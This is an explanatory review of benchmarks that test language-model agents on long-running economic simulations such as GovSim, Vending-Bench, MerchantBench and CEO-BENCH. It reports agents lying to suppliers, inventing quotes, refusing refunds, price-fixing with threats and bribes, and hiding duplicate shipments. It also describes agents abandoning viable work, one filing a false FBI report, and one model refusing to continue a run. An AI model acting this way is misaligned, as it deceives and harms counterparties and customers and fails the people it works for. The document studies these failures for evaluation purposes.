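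In one condition, the instructions described the payoffs but nothing depended on them. A second condition left out even the description. In the third, each agent had a reserve of 50 units. Its requests added to the reserve, each period cost 20 units, and an agent whose reserve reached zero was out for good. To survive all eight periods, an agent's average request *x* had to satisfy

50 + 8x − 8 × 20 > 0, or x > 13.75.

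Luck plays no part here, unlike in gambler's ruin, and an agent can calculate the minimum in advance. Yet 22% of the Claude agents, 25% of the Llama agents and 32% of the Nova agents ran out. The Claude agents that ran out had requested 13.4 units on average, just below the minimum. The Nova agents increased their requests too late, and most of their failures came in periods 5 to 7.

The persistent balance did change behaviour. Claude agents with described payoffs took 17.7 more units in the last period than in the middle of the game, while those with a persistent balance took only 6.0 more. Afterwards, the researchers asked the surviving agents how much they would take if the others took different amounts. If the others took little, Llama agents with a persistent balance said they would take 12.1 fewer units than those with described payoffs, and Nova agents 8.8 fewer, but Claude agents'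 answers didn't differ between the two conditions.

Downes and colleagues point out that their set-up had a serious flaw because one agent's withdrawals could not affect another's outcome. The simulator granted every request in full, even when the store was nearly empty, and the store could never collapse. An agent could have requested 36 units every time and finished with 178 in reserve. But the instructions described a shared store that needed restraint, so an agent that held back may have been acting sensibly. The bankruptcies are therefore weak evidence that agents manage a shrinking balance badly.

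The third condition also adds arithmetic, a displayed balance and the threat of removal at the same time. Isolating the effect of depletion would require a group that sees the same balance but stays in the game when it reaches zero. Feedback was immediate and the runs were short, so neither delayed feedback nor long runs explain the results. It is unclear whether the agents overlooked the minimum or saw it and ignored it.

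### Shared stocks that can collapse

The pilot's theme came from GovSim, a test Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, in which agents really can ruin each other. The agents share a lake of fish, a pasture or a river, take what they want each month, and then discuss it. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the stock starts at up to 100 units, whatever remains after each harvest doubles up to a maximum of 100, and the run ends after 12 rounds or when the stock falls below 5.

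Five agents who take 10 units each per round can keep harvesting indefinitely, because the remaining 50 units grow back to 100. If each takes 11, the stock before each harvest falls from 100 to 90, then 70, then 30, and the fourth harvest empties the lake. The group gets 195 units instead of the 600 it could have taken over 12 rounds. After the first round the stock is down by only a tenth, so the early feedback gives little warning.

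*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models in the original study sustained the resource, and that most failures came from an inability to reason about the long-term effects of harvesting. That would mean the models mostly failed to foresee the problem, rather than failing to act on it. GovSim's optional hint supports this reading because it provides the missing forecast: it describes what would happen if everybody took as much as the agent is about to take. So does a 2025 study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences preserved a shared resource better than short-sighted ones.

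Later studies have mostly used GovSim to examine relations between agents. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent the right to seize everything left in the pool. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varies how agents relate to one another in groups of three and five. *Theory of Scene* removes both the discussion and the hint, so agents have to coordinate without help.

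*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) varies scarcity directly, across three levels in a fishery shared by five agents. The first level has enough for all five, the second has just enough, and the third has too little for all of them to live on the harvest alone. The agents can write rules as short programs and vote on them. They wrote rules that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted them down. An agent that votes against expelling another may have understood the problem and objected to the solution, so this may not be another case of agents failing to apply a remedy they know. Longer reasoning helped somewhat. So did a treasury that the researchers had filled in advance, which suggests that a reserve gives a group some protection from its own slow decisions.

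### Balancing tasks that turn into maximising one thing

Agents can also fail on long tasks when feedback is immediate and nothing is scarce. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per model on each. The model saw the current numbers, answered with one or two more, and received a reward at every step. The tasks were to:

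- harvest potatoes without exhausting a supply that grows back;
- keep one quantity near a target despite random changes;
- keep two such quantities near their targets;
- divide ten units per step between two goals, each of which pays less the more the model has already collected for it.

Both models did well with a single target. On the potato task, GPT-4o mini harvested too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much, though it never used up the supply. The serious failures occurred when the models had two quantities to manage. In one run, GPT-4o mini had to keep both near 100. From step 31 it raised one of them by 15, then 20, then 25, and the increases kept growing, with a few interruptions, to 325 per step by the end. That quantity finished almost 11,000 above its target. In another run, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided its ten units fairly evenly but gave all ten to the same goal in each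 of the last 90 steps.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no failure rates. They describe the failures as frequent, publish annotated examples, and note that some runs went well to the end. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, argues that averages would hide the pattern, because failures start at different steps and a run that maximises the first quantity cancels out one that maximises the second. That is a good reason not to average the quantities, but the failed runs could still be counted. Without that count, it is hard to say how serious the problem was even for these two models.

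The models may fail because they fall back on maximising when they lose track of a task, or because they continue the pattern of their own recent answers, as in the self-conditioning experiments. The sequence 15, 20, 25, 30 fits the second explanation well, since a text predictor would continue a list that way. A hint that balancing works better improved results on the fourth task but didn't stop every failure, so a lack of understanding can't be the whole cause. Because the answers were bare numbers, it is unclear whether a model noticed that it had gone wrong.

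The tasks show that models can start to fail well into a run but long before the context window is full. They don't separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the visible history. A simple control would restart the model at step 50 with the same quantities and no history. If it then balanced them correctly, the cause of the failure would be its own earlier answers. There seems to be no published rerun on newer models. Reasoning models resisted self-conditioning in the earlier experiments, so they may do better here too, but this is untested.

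In the tasks with targets, the supply was unlimited, so a model could escalate for 70 steps without running out. Pihlakas and colleagues point to a 2025 experiment by Seungpil Lee and colleagues in which escalation could use up a model's money. Language models played simulated slot machines and went bankrupt substantially more often when they could choose their own bets and targets. Larger bets alone would raise the risk of bankruptcy, but the models also behaved more irrationally, for example by chasing their losses.

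## Vending-Bench: one simulated machine over months and a year

Vending-Bench combines persistence, resource depletion and delayed feedback in one small business. An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine, pays $2 a day to operate it, and has to order stock days before it can sell any. Backlund and Petersson (2025) kept each task easy so that failures would come from the length of the run rather than the difficulty of the work. They founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses.

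### How the simulation works

The agent finds wholesalers with a search engine and emails them. If the address is real, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the reply, using facts about that company from the web. To order, the agent names the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account to charge, and the goods arrive a few days later. The agent instructs a second agent to do the physical work, such as filling the machine, setting prices and collecting cash.

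GPT-4o also sets three numbers for each product: a reference price, the usual sales at that price, and an elasticity, which determines how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of 2, for example, a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by about 20%. Each day's sales are roughly

sales = usual sales × price effect × weekday × month × weather × variety.

The variety factor raises sales for a good range of products, but can cut them by up to half if there are too many. The simulator then adds random noise and limits sales to the stock available.

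Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which includes unsold stock at its wholesale price. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, though it can save notes and look them up later.

### The 2025 results

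Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each and had one person do the task for five hours. The last two columns give averages.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Day sales stopped | Day the context window filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | still selling on day 67, the last | – |
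| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the person on average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in its worst run. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run and four that failed within a few days without a sale. The person thought they were very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played, but they played only once, which isn't enough to confirm that.

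Most of the failed agents stopped trading long before they had lost everything. At $2 a day, $500 covers 250 days of fees, but o3-mini, the longest-lasting of the four main models, only reached day 222. Backlund and Petersson write that every model had runs that went bankrupt. Since no run in the table ended with a net worth below $157, the bankrupt agents must still have owned stock or had cash in the machine.

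Vending-Bench also tests GPT-4o mini with different reserves and fees, using five runs per setting. With $100 instead of $500, the agent sold far fewer items, because it had less time to place an order before the fees used up its money. With $2,500 it sold slightly more, but the runs varied too much to be sure of the difference. With a fee of $5 a day, no run reached day 100, when an agent that never sells anything runs out of its $500. Removing the fee didn't raise sales either, because the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. Results from one weak model are limited evidence, but few experiments change the size of the reserve while keeping the rest of the business the same.

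### An order that had not arrived

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days and went wrong as follows:

1. The agent ordered stock and received a confirmation with an expected delivery date.
2. It assumed that the goods had arrived and told its helper to fill the machine. They had not, so the helper reported an error.
3. The agent treated the error as a system failure. It also believed, wrongly, that the run would end after ten days without sales, and it searched for a support team that did not exist.
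4. It sent out emails announcing that the business had closed.
5. The $2 fee continued. The agent took this for theft and reported it to the FBI as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime".
6. The harness kept telling it to continue. The agent replied that "the business is dead" and did no more work in the remaining 685 messages.

The agent calculated that it had paid $24 in fees and had $476 left. It could have recovered by checking the stock again later that day. A benchmark that reset the simulation after the failed restocking would have missed everything that followed.

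The same misreading of deliveries started many of the other failures. o3-mini also looked for someone to resolve the problem, and later typed its tool calls as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none took effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and then sent the supplier daily legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed, but hundreds of messages later it compared the dates of a delivery email and its restocking attempt, identified what had happened, and started selling again.

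Much of the spread between runs occurs because goods in the simulation can arrive after the agent's morning check. The same models might have scored much better with morning deliveries, so we can't use the scores to estimate how often agents would derail in another business. But the logs show how badly these models handled a small, temporary problem.

### The role of the context window

Backlund and Petersson found little sign that agents collapse because the context window fills and they start to lose old information. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was 0.167.

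That figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which appears to have completed only one run, since its average and worst results are identical. Without this model, the correlation is about 0.81. Even a low correlation wouldn't rule out forgetting, because the agent keeps losing information after the context window fills and may not need a lost fact until weeks later.

The results for individual models are better evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context window had filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with more visible history, in line with the million-token experiment in *No Reset*. A full window therefore doesn't trigger the typical collapse, but the 2025 data can't show how much forgetting contributed to it.

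### Vending-Bench 2: a full year

Andon Labs' successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, keeps the $500 starting balance and $2 daily fee but runs for a simulated year, so an agent that sells nothing runs out of money after 250 days. Some suppliers now try to exploit the agent with extreme prices or bait-and-switch offers, and even honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. The agent gets better tools for notes and reminders. Its instructions state that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year, so unsold stock no longer counts.

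On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance over five runs, $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models, with six runs each. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. GPT-6 Sol cost $104 per run in model fees, compared with $810 for GPT-6 Astra.

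The early collapses have largely disappeared among the best models. Andon Labs reports that these models use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas every model in 2025 did less as time went on. The small spread in GPT-6 Astra's scores supports this. If even one of its five runs had ended with nothing, the standard error would be at least a quarter of the average score, or about $3,900, but the leaderboard gives a margin of only $1,074.

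Weaker models still fail. Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35, little better than an agent that does nothing. Even the best scores are far below the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs has estimated a good strategy could earn in a year. The top models differ in how well they find cheap suppliers and negotiate, so their scores now depend on business skill as well as persistence.

A profitable year in Vending-Bench does not mean that an agent can handle every kind of delayed consequence. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied its starting money by 18 there but lost money on average in SMB Bench when short deliveries could drive customers away.

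### Lies, refused refunds and price-fixing

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email one another. In July 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 there. In one episode, which Reece (2026) quotes from TechCrunch, the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

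Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on one from TechCrunch. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to a "management" address and demanded a penalty. Management acknowledged every complaint but never intervened.

Opus 5 also tried to fix prices. *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) recounts that it first objected that this is illegal under the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later went ahead and used threats and bribes when GPT-5.6 Sol refused. It broke 11 truces, compared with two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. Outside the cartels, Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes to push suppliers' prices down and refused to pay refunds.

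Andon Labs found similar behavior in most of the newer models. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose.

| Model | Average balance, playing alone | Conduct reported, alone or in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
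| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes; refused refunds; proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion about 30 times |

Grok 4.7 wrote a standing policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments. Notes kept from day to day can preserve misconduct as well as false rules.

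The bank balance does not show any of this misconduct. A dollar that the agent saves by inventing a quote counts the same as one it saves by finding a cheaper supplier, and Andon Labs discovered the difference only by reading the logs. The score also omits whatever would happen after the last day, when a cheated supplier might sue or a regulator might fine the cartel. Even within the year, misconduct may have too few consequences. Andon Labs lists weekday, season, weather and price among the influences on sales, but not how the agent has treated its customers. If refusing a refund has no effect on later sales, it is more profitable than paying.

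It is less clear how much the misconduct raises scores. GPT-6 Astra came first without lying, so a high score doesn't require it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. But according to Novak, Anthropic had dropped training that covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, so the model may have earned less because it bargained badly or fell for scams.

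The simulation may also encourage behaviour that the models would avoid elsewhere. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the results don't prove Opus 5 would act this way in a live business. The agents had instructions to maximise one number, and the only authority they could contact never punished anyone.

### Suppliers played by a language model

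Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-BENCH*, criticise Vending-Bench because a supplier played by a language model can reward an agent's unrealistic verbal promises. For example, an agent could get a discount today by promising a huge order next month, then never place the order. *CEO-BENCH* instead simulates a company in which explicit rules decide almost every outcome.

One of Opus 5.5's lies shows how a supplier's response can affect the score. The agent was paying $1.35 per soda and had asked its supplier for $1.00 without success. It then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00. The second supplier matched the invented price, though a real wholesaler might have asked for an invoice. On 3,000 sodas, saving 35 cents each would come to $1,050, about a ninth of Opus 5.5's average final balance.

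Suppliers played by models also make runs hard to repeat. The same email can get a different answer each time, and the model behind the supplier may change between evaluations. Replaying a single decision, as researchers did in SMB Bench, could therefore also change the suppliers' replies, making it harder to measure how much a given lie earned. Averaging over several runs reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. Opus 5 ranks above Claude Opus 4.7 on the leaderboard by $245, with margins of $2,094 and $1,181.

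There is still a good case for suppliers that can respond to anything. Andon Labs added the hostile suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands because of problems it had met with real vending machines. A supplier with fixed rules can react only to moves that its designer foresaw. If an agent can enter only a price and a quantity, it cannot invent a competitor's quote, and the evaluator never learns that it would. The finding that agents lie to suppliers therefore deserves more confidence than the amount they earn by lying. Real suppliers and customers would be a better test of the earnings, and Andon Labs now has agents start real businesses in its *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

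## Simulated shops and companies measured against people and simple rules

The balances in Vending-Bench are hard to judge because the only points of comparison are one person's five-hour session in 2025 and Andon Labs' own estimate of what a good strategy could earn. Three newer simulations provide more to compare against. The first compares agents with three people and a simple rule running the same shop. The second compares agents only with a simple rule, and the third compares them with a policy that can read the simulator's hidden data. A fourth compares 18 models only with one another, but it scores skills such as negotiation and avoiding fraud separately.

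### A shop with 98,843 products to choose from

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has agents run an online shop for 365 simulated days. It uses real products from 1688, Alibaba's wholesale marketplace, and each product's daily orders from June 2025 to May 2026. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan, and it can list up to 50 products at a time. Twice per simulated day, it gets a summary of the shop and can then search the catalogue, list or remove products, change prices and look into orders.

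The shop holds no stock. When a customer orders something, the simulator immediately buys it from the supplier with the shop's cash. The customer's payment reaches the cash balance up to a week after delivery, which is at most about 12 days after the order if nothing delays the shipment. Refunds and bad reviews also arrive late. A rush of profitable orders can empty the account before the customers' payments arrive, and the shop pays a fine for every order it can't afford to fill. Unpaid fines come out of the deposit, and the shop closes for good when the deposit is gone.

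The expected number of orders for a product in a given hour is

orders = real demand × time of day × shop rating × exposure × price effect.

A new listing starts at 20% exposure, reaches 100% after two weeks, and then declines towards 10%. Six months after the peak, its exposure is about 27%. So a shop loses traffic if the agent stops replacing old listings, even if the agent does nothing wrong.

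The shop's rating applies to all its products. A new shop starts at 4.0, and this starting value has a weight of 20. A bad review counts as a score of 1 with a weight of 2, so a single early one lowers the rating to

(20 × 4 + 2 × 1) / (20 + 2) ≈ 3.73.

When the shop's rating falls below 3.8, it loses a star and every product gets 20% fewer orders. But the rating recovers easily, because each normal order counts as a 4.5 with a weight of 1, so three of them bring it back above 3.8.

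### People sold far more

Shi and colleagues tested eight models three times in each of two harnesses, ReAct and Hermes. ReAct is a minimal loop that offers only the shop's own tools. Hermes adds code execution, planning, long-term memory and reusable instructions that the agent writes for itself. For comparison, three people with no e-commerce experience each ran the shop once, over five calendar days. The researchers also tested a simple rule in three runs. Each day, it removed products that had supplier problems or had not sold for a week, and replaced them using keywords from a market report that the agents could also read.

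The table shows average final assets in yuan and, for each operator's least active 30 days, the share of decision points at which the operator used at least one shop tool.

| Operator | Assets, ReAct | Assets, Hermes | Lowest activity, ReAct | Lowest activity, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20,660 | 59,460 | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40,890 | 52,930 | 99% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 | 25,730 | 42,320 | 53% | 63% |
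| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31,890 | 35,560 | 45% | 32% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 20,740 | 29,420 | 52% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14,470 | 24,690 | 41% | 62% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24,990 | 23,960 | 11% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6,560 | 16,710 | 31% | 33% |

The people averaged 217,610 yuan, and the simple rule averaged 24,480 yuan. Both were active at every decision point. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, reached 27.3% of the people's average. All 16 combinations made money on average, and ten beat the rule.

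People earned more mainly because they sold more. They averaged 9,442 orders, compared with 1,929 for Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, though their profit per order was lower, at about 23 yuan compared with 29. Something went wrong with 12.5% of their orders, which was also typical of the agents.

They were better at following the market. In June, the average product on their shelves had higher demand than 56% of the catalogue, rising to over 80% by December. They also moved to more expensive products as their cash grew, and returned to cheap ones when an experiment failed. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.6 stayed at much the same price level all year.

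Three people are too few to show what a typical beginner would earn. They also worked through a dashboard instead of text tools, which may have helped them. But their average was nearly four times what the best agents earned, so only a large error would erase the gap. The eight models predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the gap may have narrowed since July 2026.

The order of the top two models is much less certain. Qwen3.7-Max leads GPT-5.6 Sol by only 6,500 yuan, but its three runs with Hermes varied so much that its average has a standard error of about 19,000 yuan.

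### Fading activity, an abandoned shop and a false rule

Several agents became less active as the year went on. Qwen3.7-Max with ReAct was active at 68% of decision points in the first quarter and 23% in the last. A larger share of its remaining tool calls checked for supplier problems, and it seldom looked for new products or changed prices on its own initiative.

This can explain only part of the gap to people. GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct stayed active all year and made almost as many tool calls as the people (7,257 against 8,311), but it ended with only 19% of their assets. The rule also never slowed down, but it earned less than many agents that did. Across the 16 combinations, those that used more tools tended to earn more, but an agent may also have less reason to act when its shop is failing.

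In one run with Hermes, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover. It then did nothing at 355 of the remaining 523 decision points, although it could still have listed new products. The early Vending-Bench agents gave up on viable businesses in much the same way.

In one of its Hermes runs, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that removing weak products would concentrate customers on the remaining ones. Its shelf shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Each product in the simulator has its own demand, so removing one sends no customers to the others. The agent's instructions included a warning that empty slots reduce exposure.

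The agent may have kept the rule because it seemed to work. Suppose three products sell ten, six and two units a week, an average of six. If the agent drops the weakest, the average rises to eight, but total sales fall from 18 to 16. An agent that tracks sales per product will see an improvement each time it drops its weakest product. Opus 4.8 kept dated hypotheses in its memory and marked them validated or rejected, but this doesn't help if the agent tests them against a misleading number.

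Qwen3.7-Max did correct another false belief. On day 282, it misremembered day 285 as the end of the run and stopped filling empty slots. It noticed the error when the run continued past day 285, but there was no such date that would expose the rule about concentrating customers as false.

Shi and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often agents adopt such rules. But Opus 4.8's product range shrank in more than one run. It averaged only 22 to 24 active products in both harnesses, compared with 49 for the people. It still finished fourth of the eight models with Hermes, so a costly false rule doesn't necessarily ruin a business or put an agent last.

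### Companies that run out of cash

In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to pay for stock before it can sell any. It starts with 100,000 yuan, runs up to four online shops for a year and negotiates with 576 suppliers. After the agent ships an order, the platform holds the customer's payment for nine days and then releases it to a wallet, and the agent has to withdraw it from there. In one example, a 40-unit purchase for 2,447 yuan brings in its first cash on day 16. The run ends if the bank balance is negative on ten mornings in a row.

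Each of the 18 models had five runs, and ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. Two GPT-5.5 runs failed on day 17 because the agent had spent too much before any revenue settled, though the goods might well have sold at a profit.

GPT-5.5 still came third overall, with average final assets of 702,000 yuan. Two of its five runs ended with little, so the other three must have averaged over a million. An owner with only one company would want to know about the two failures as well as the average.

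Some agents were short of cash only because they hadn't collected it. Seventeen runs had at least one morning with a negative balance, and there were 177 such mornings in total. On 66 of those mornings, the wallet held enough money to cover the shortfall, so a single withdrawal would have fixed it.

Holding more cash doesn't guarantee a better result. Three models that kept at least 15,000 yuan in the bank in every run finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. The two top earners, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, held the smallest average cash reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. As in gambler's ruin, larger stakes can raise both the average gain and the risk of losing everything.

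Bankruptcy was much more common in CEO-BENCH. Chen and colleagues gave each agent $1 million and 500 days to build a subscription software company. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for development and negotiates with large customers. It can query 19 database tables, but it has to infer what customers want and how much they would pay. Advertising and development cost money weeks before they bring in revenue, and the run ends as soon as cash drops below zero.

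Thirteen of the 16 models went bankrupt in at least one of their three runs, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt at around day 190 in the other two. The other three models, Qwen3.7-Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6, never went bankrupt but lost most of their money. Even their best runs finished with $365,000, $75,000 and $44,000, respectively.

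Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, was down to about $626,000 on day 30 but ended with $12.6 million. A one-month test would have recorded a heavy loss. Short tests can underrate an agent that invests well and overrate one whose problems come later.

Even when Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents about the limit, no model they tested finished above its starting balance. They conclude that models are also weak at pursuing short-term goals. That seems fair, since an agent that knows it has only 50 days should avoid investments that can't pay off in time.

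CEO-BENCH also has an artificial ending. The score counts only the cash on the last day, so an agent can profit from running the company down. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 but still got full credit for its $11.3 million.

Most agents also failed in a simulated supermarket. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses sales records from the 1990s to model a shop with 96 products. The agent starts with 30,000 in cash and pays rent of 600 a day, so it could last 50 days without buying or selling anything. Four of the seven models lasted only 58 to 73 days. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro reached the end of the 180 days, but their net worth had fallen to 24,351 and 10,121 respectively. These are each model's best runs, so a typical run was probably worse.

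Results were similar in YC-Bench, a year-long simulation of a start-up. Only three of 12 models ended the year with a profit, according to SuanNi's *How Top AI Models Survived a Year‑Long Virtual Startup Simulation*.

### How fair are the comparisons with simple rules?

No agent in CEO-BENCH did as well as a simple rule, which finished with $15.8 million. The rule sets fixed prices, spends a fixed amount every day on advertising and development for one group of customers, and buys more computing capacity as usage grows. It uses no language model and hardly adapts.

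But the rule had two advantages. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on the same random seed used for the agents' runs and reported the best. The rule was also built with knowledge of which advertising channel works best for its customers, whereas the agents had to work that out from sales data. Its result therefore shows that a steady strategy can pay off in this market, but a manager without inside knowledge might not have found that strategy. It would be fairer to choose the rule on some seeds and compare it with the agents on others.

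The rule in *MerchantBench* is a fairer comparison because it uses only information the agents also have. More than half of the combinations of model and harness beat it, so the result in CEO-BENCH doesn't mean agents always lose to simple rules.

RetailBench compares agents with a policy that has even more information, because it can read each supplier's true quality and the effect of every news event. This policy ended with a net worth of 131,510, more than five times GPT-5.5's. Zhang and colleagues stress that it isn't optimal, so a better result is possible. But an agent without the hidden data might not be able to get close to that net worth, so the gap alone doesn't show how much of the shortfall is due to the agent's mistakes.

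Every product has five suppliers, and the cheapest always has the lowest quality. Across all models, agents chose the cheapest supplier for 55.6% of order lines and the best one for 21.5%, close to the 20% expected from picking at random. They could see the price at once, while poor quality led to returns and bad reviews only later. They could have looked up each supplier's return rate before ordering, but they often didn't, or didn't act on it.

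Agents in SMB Bench also failed to act on delayed costs. We can't be sure the cheap suppliers caused the losses here, because nobody reran the same shops with better suppliers and everything else unchanged. The agents also ordered or repriced only one to eight products on an average day, while the privileged policy handled 38. As in *MerchantBench*, they seem to have managed too small a part of the business.

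### Rich despite being cheated

GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most in E-Commerce Bench, turning 100,000 yuan into an average of 1.43 million. But it spent 18.5% of its purchasing budget on dishonest suppliers and ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 spent 0.12% on them and ended with 259,000 yuan.

The simulator's design partly explains this. Some of the dishonest suppliers overcharge, but stay within the range of honest prices. Others deliver only 60% to 70% of an order, or send defective goods. An agent can therefore absorb the losses if it sells enough. If the suppliers had kept the money and delivered nothing, GPT-5.6 Sol might have lost its lead. The final balance depends on how harmful the designers made the fraud, so Fan and colleagues were right to report fraud separately.

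Agents often went back to the same dishonest suppliers. Of the 1,141 deals with them, 943 involved an item that the agent agreed to buy from the same supplier at least twice. For 17 of the 18 models, dishonest suppliers accounted for a larger share of deals late in the year than early on, even though the agents had more evidence by then.

The year-long run also shows whether agents learn to negotiate. Fan and colleagues looked at 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, whose hidden minimum price never changes. An agent that remembers its best price so far can start the next negotiation from it. The researchers measured how far each new price was above the agent's previous best, then repeated this with the agent's prices in random order.

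For 16 of the 18 models, the real order was worse than the random one, which means these agents tended to get good prices early and pay more later. They may have lost the old prices when the harness deleted the oldest messages. Notes would have preserved those prices, but only 2.1% of the agents' tool calls involved memory. Fan and colleagues didn't test whether better notes would lower the prices, so forgetting is only one possible cause.

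The best learner was Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, from the Alibaba team that built the benchmark. Alibaba researchers also worked on *MerchantBench*, where another Qwen model came first. This overlap is a good reason for others to repeat the tests, though it isn't evidence of bias and both groups have released their code.

E-Commerce Bench gives less support to the idea that agents get worse the longer they run. Growth slowed after the first quarter but didn't generally collapse towards the end of the year. The agents kept shipping orders and withdrawing money, but they didn't get better at buying.

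### Do short-task scores predict these results?

To some extent they do. The table compares four models on separate tasks and in the two largest simulations. The SWE-bench Verified scores come from Digital Applied (2026), a company blog. The scores for Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of separate command-line tasks, come from Snorkel AI.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | E-Commerce Bench, average (yuan) | CEO-BENCH, best run | CEO-BENCH, bankrupt runs |
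|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 34.1% | 805,000 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 34.6% | 1,431,000 | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | – | 498,000 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | – | 259,000 | $0.07 million | 1 of 3 |

The three Claude models rank in the same order on SWE-bench Verified and in both simulations, but the differences in earnings are far larger than the differences in coding scores. Opus 4.8 is one percentage point ahead of Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, yet it earned nearly twice as much in E-Commerce Bench and did over 30 times better in CEO-BENCH. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have almost the same score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished far ahead in one simulation and slightly behind in the other.

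Fable 5's results in CEO-BENCH call for some caution. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues noted on the project's website that one of Fable 5's three runs had stopped because the model refused to continue. In the other two, Opus 4.8 sometimes answered in its place.

General capability seems to carry over to long runs. In E-Commerce Bench, each newer Qwen model earned more than the one before, from about 1,000 yuan for Qwen3.5-Plus to 416,000 for Qwen3.8-Max-Preview. The stronger models in CEO-BENCH also had more of the skills a manager needs. When Chen and colleagues asked for cash forecasts four weeks ahead, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three weaker models. They also directed more of their advertising to the best channel, which they had to discover from the data.

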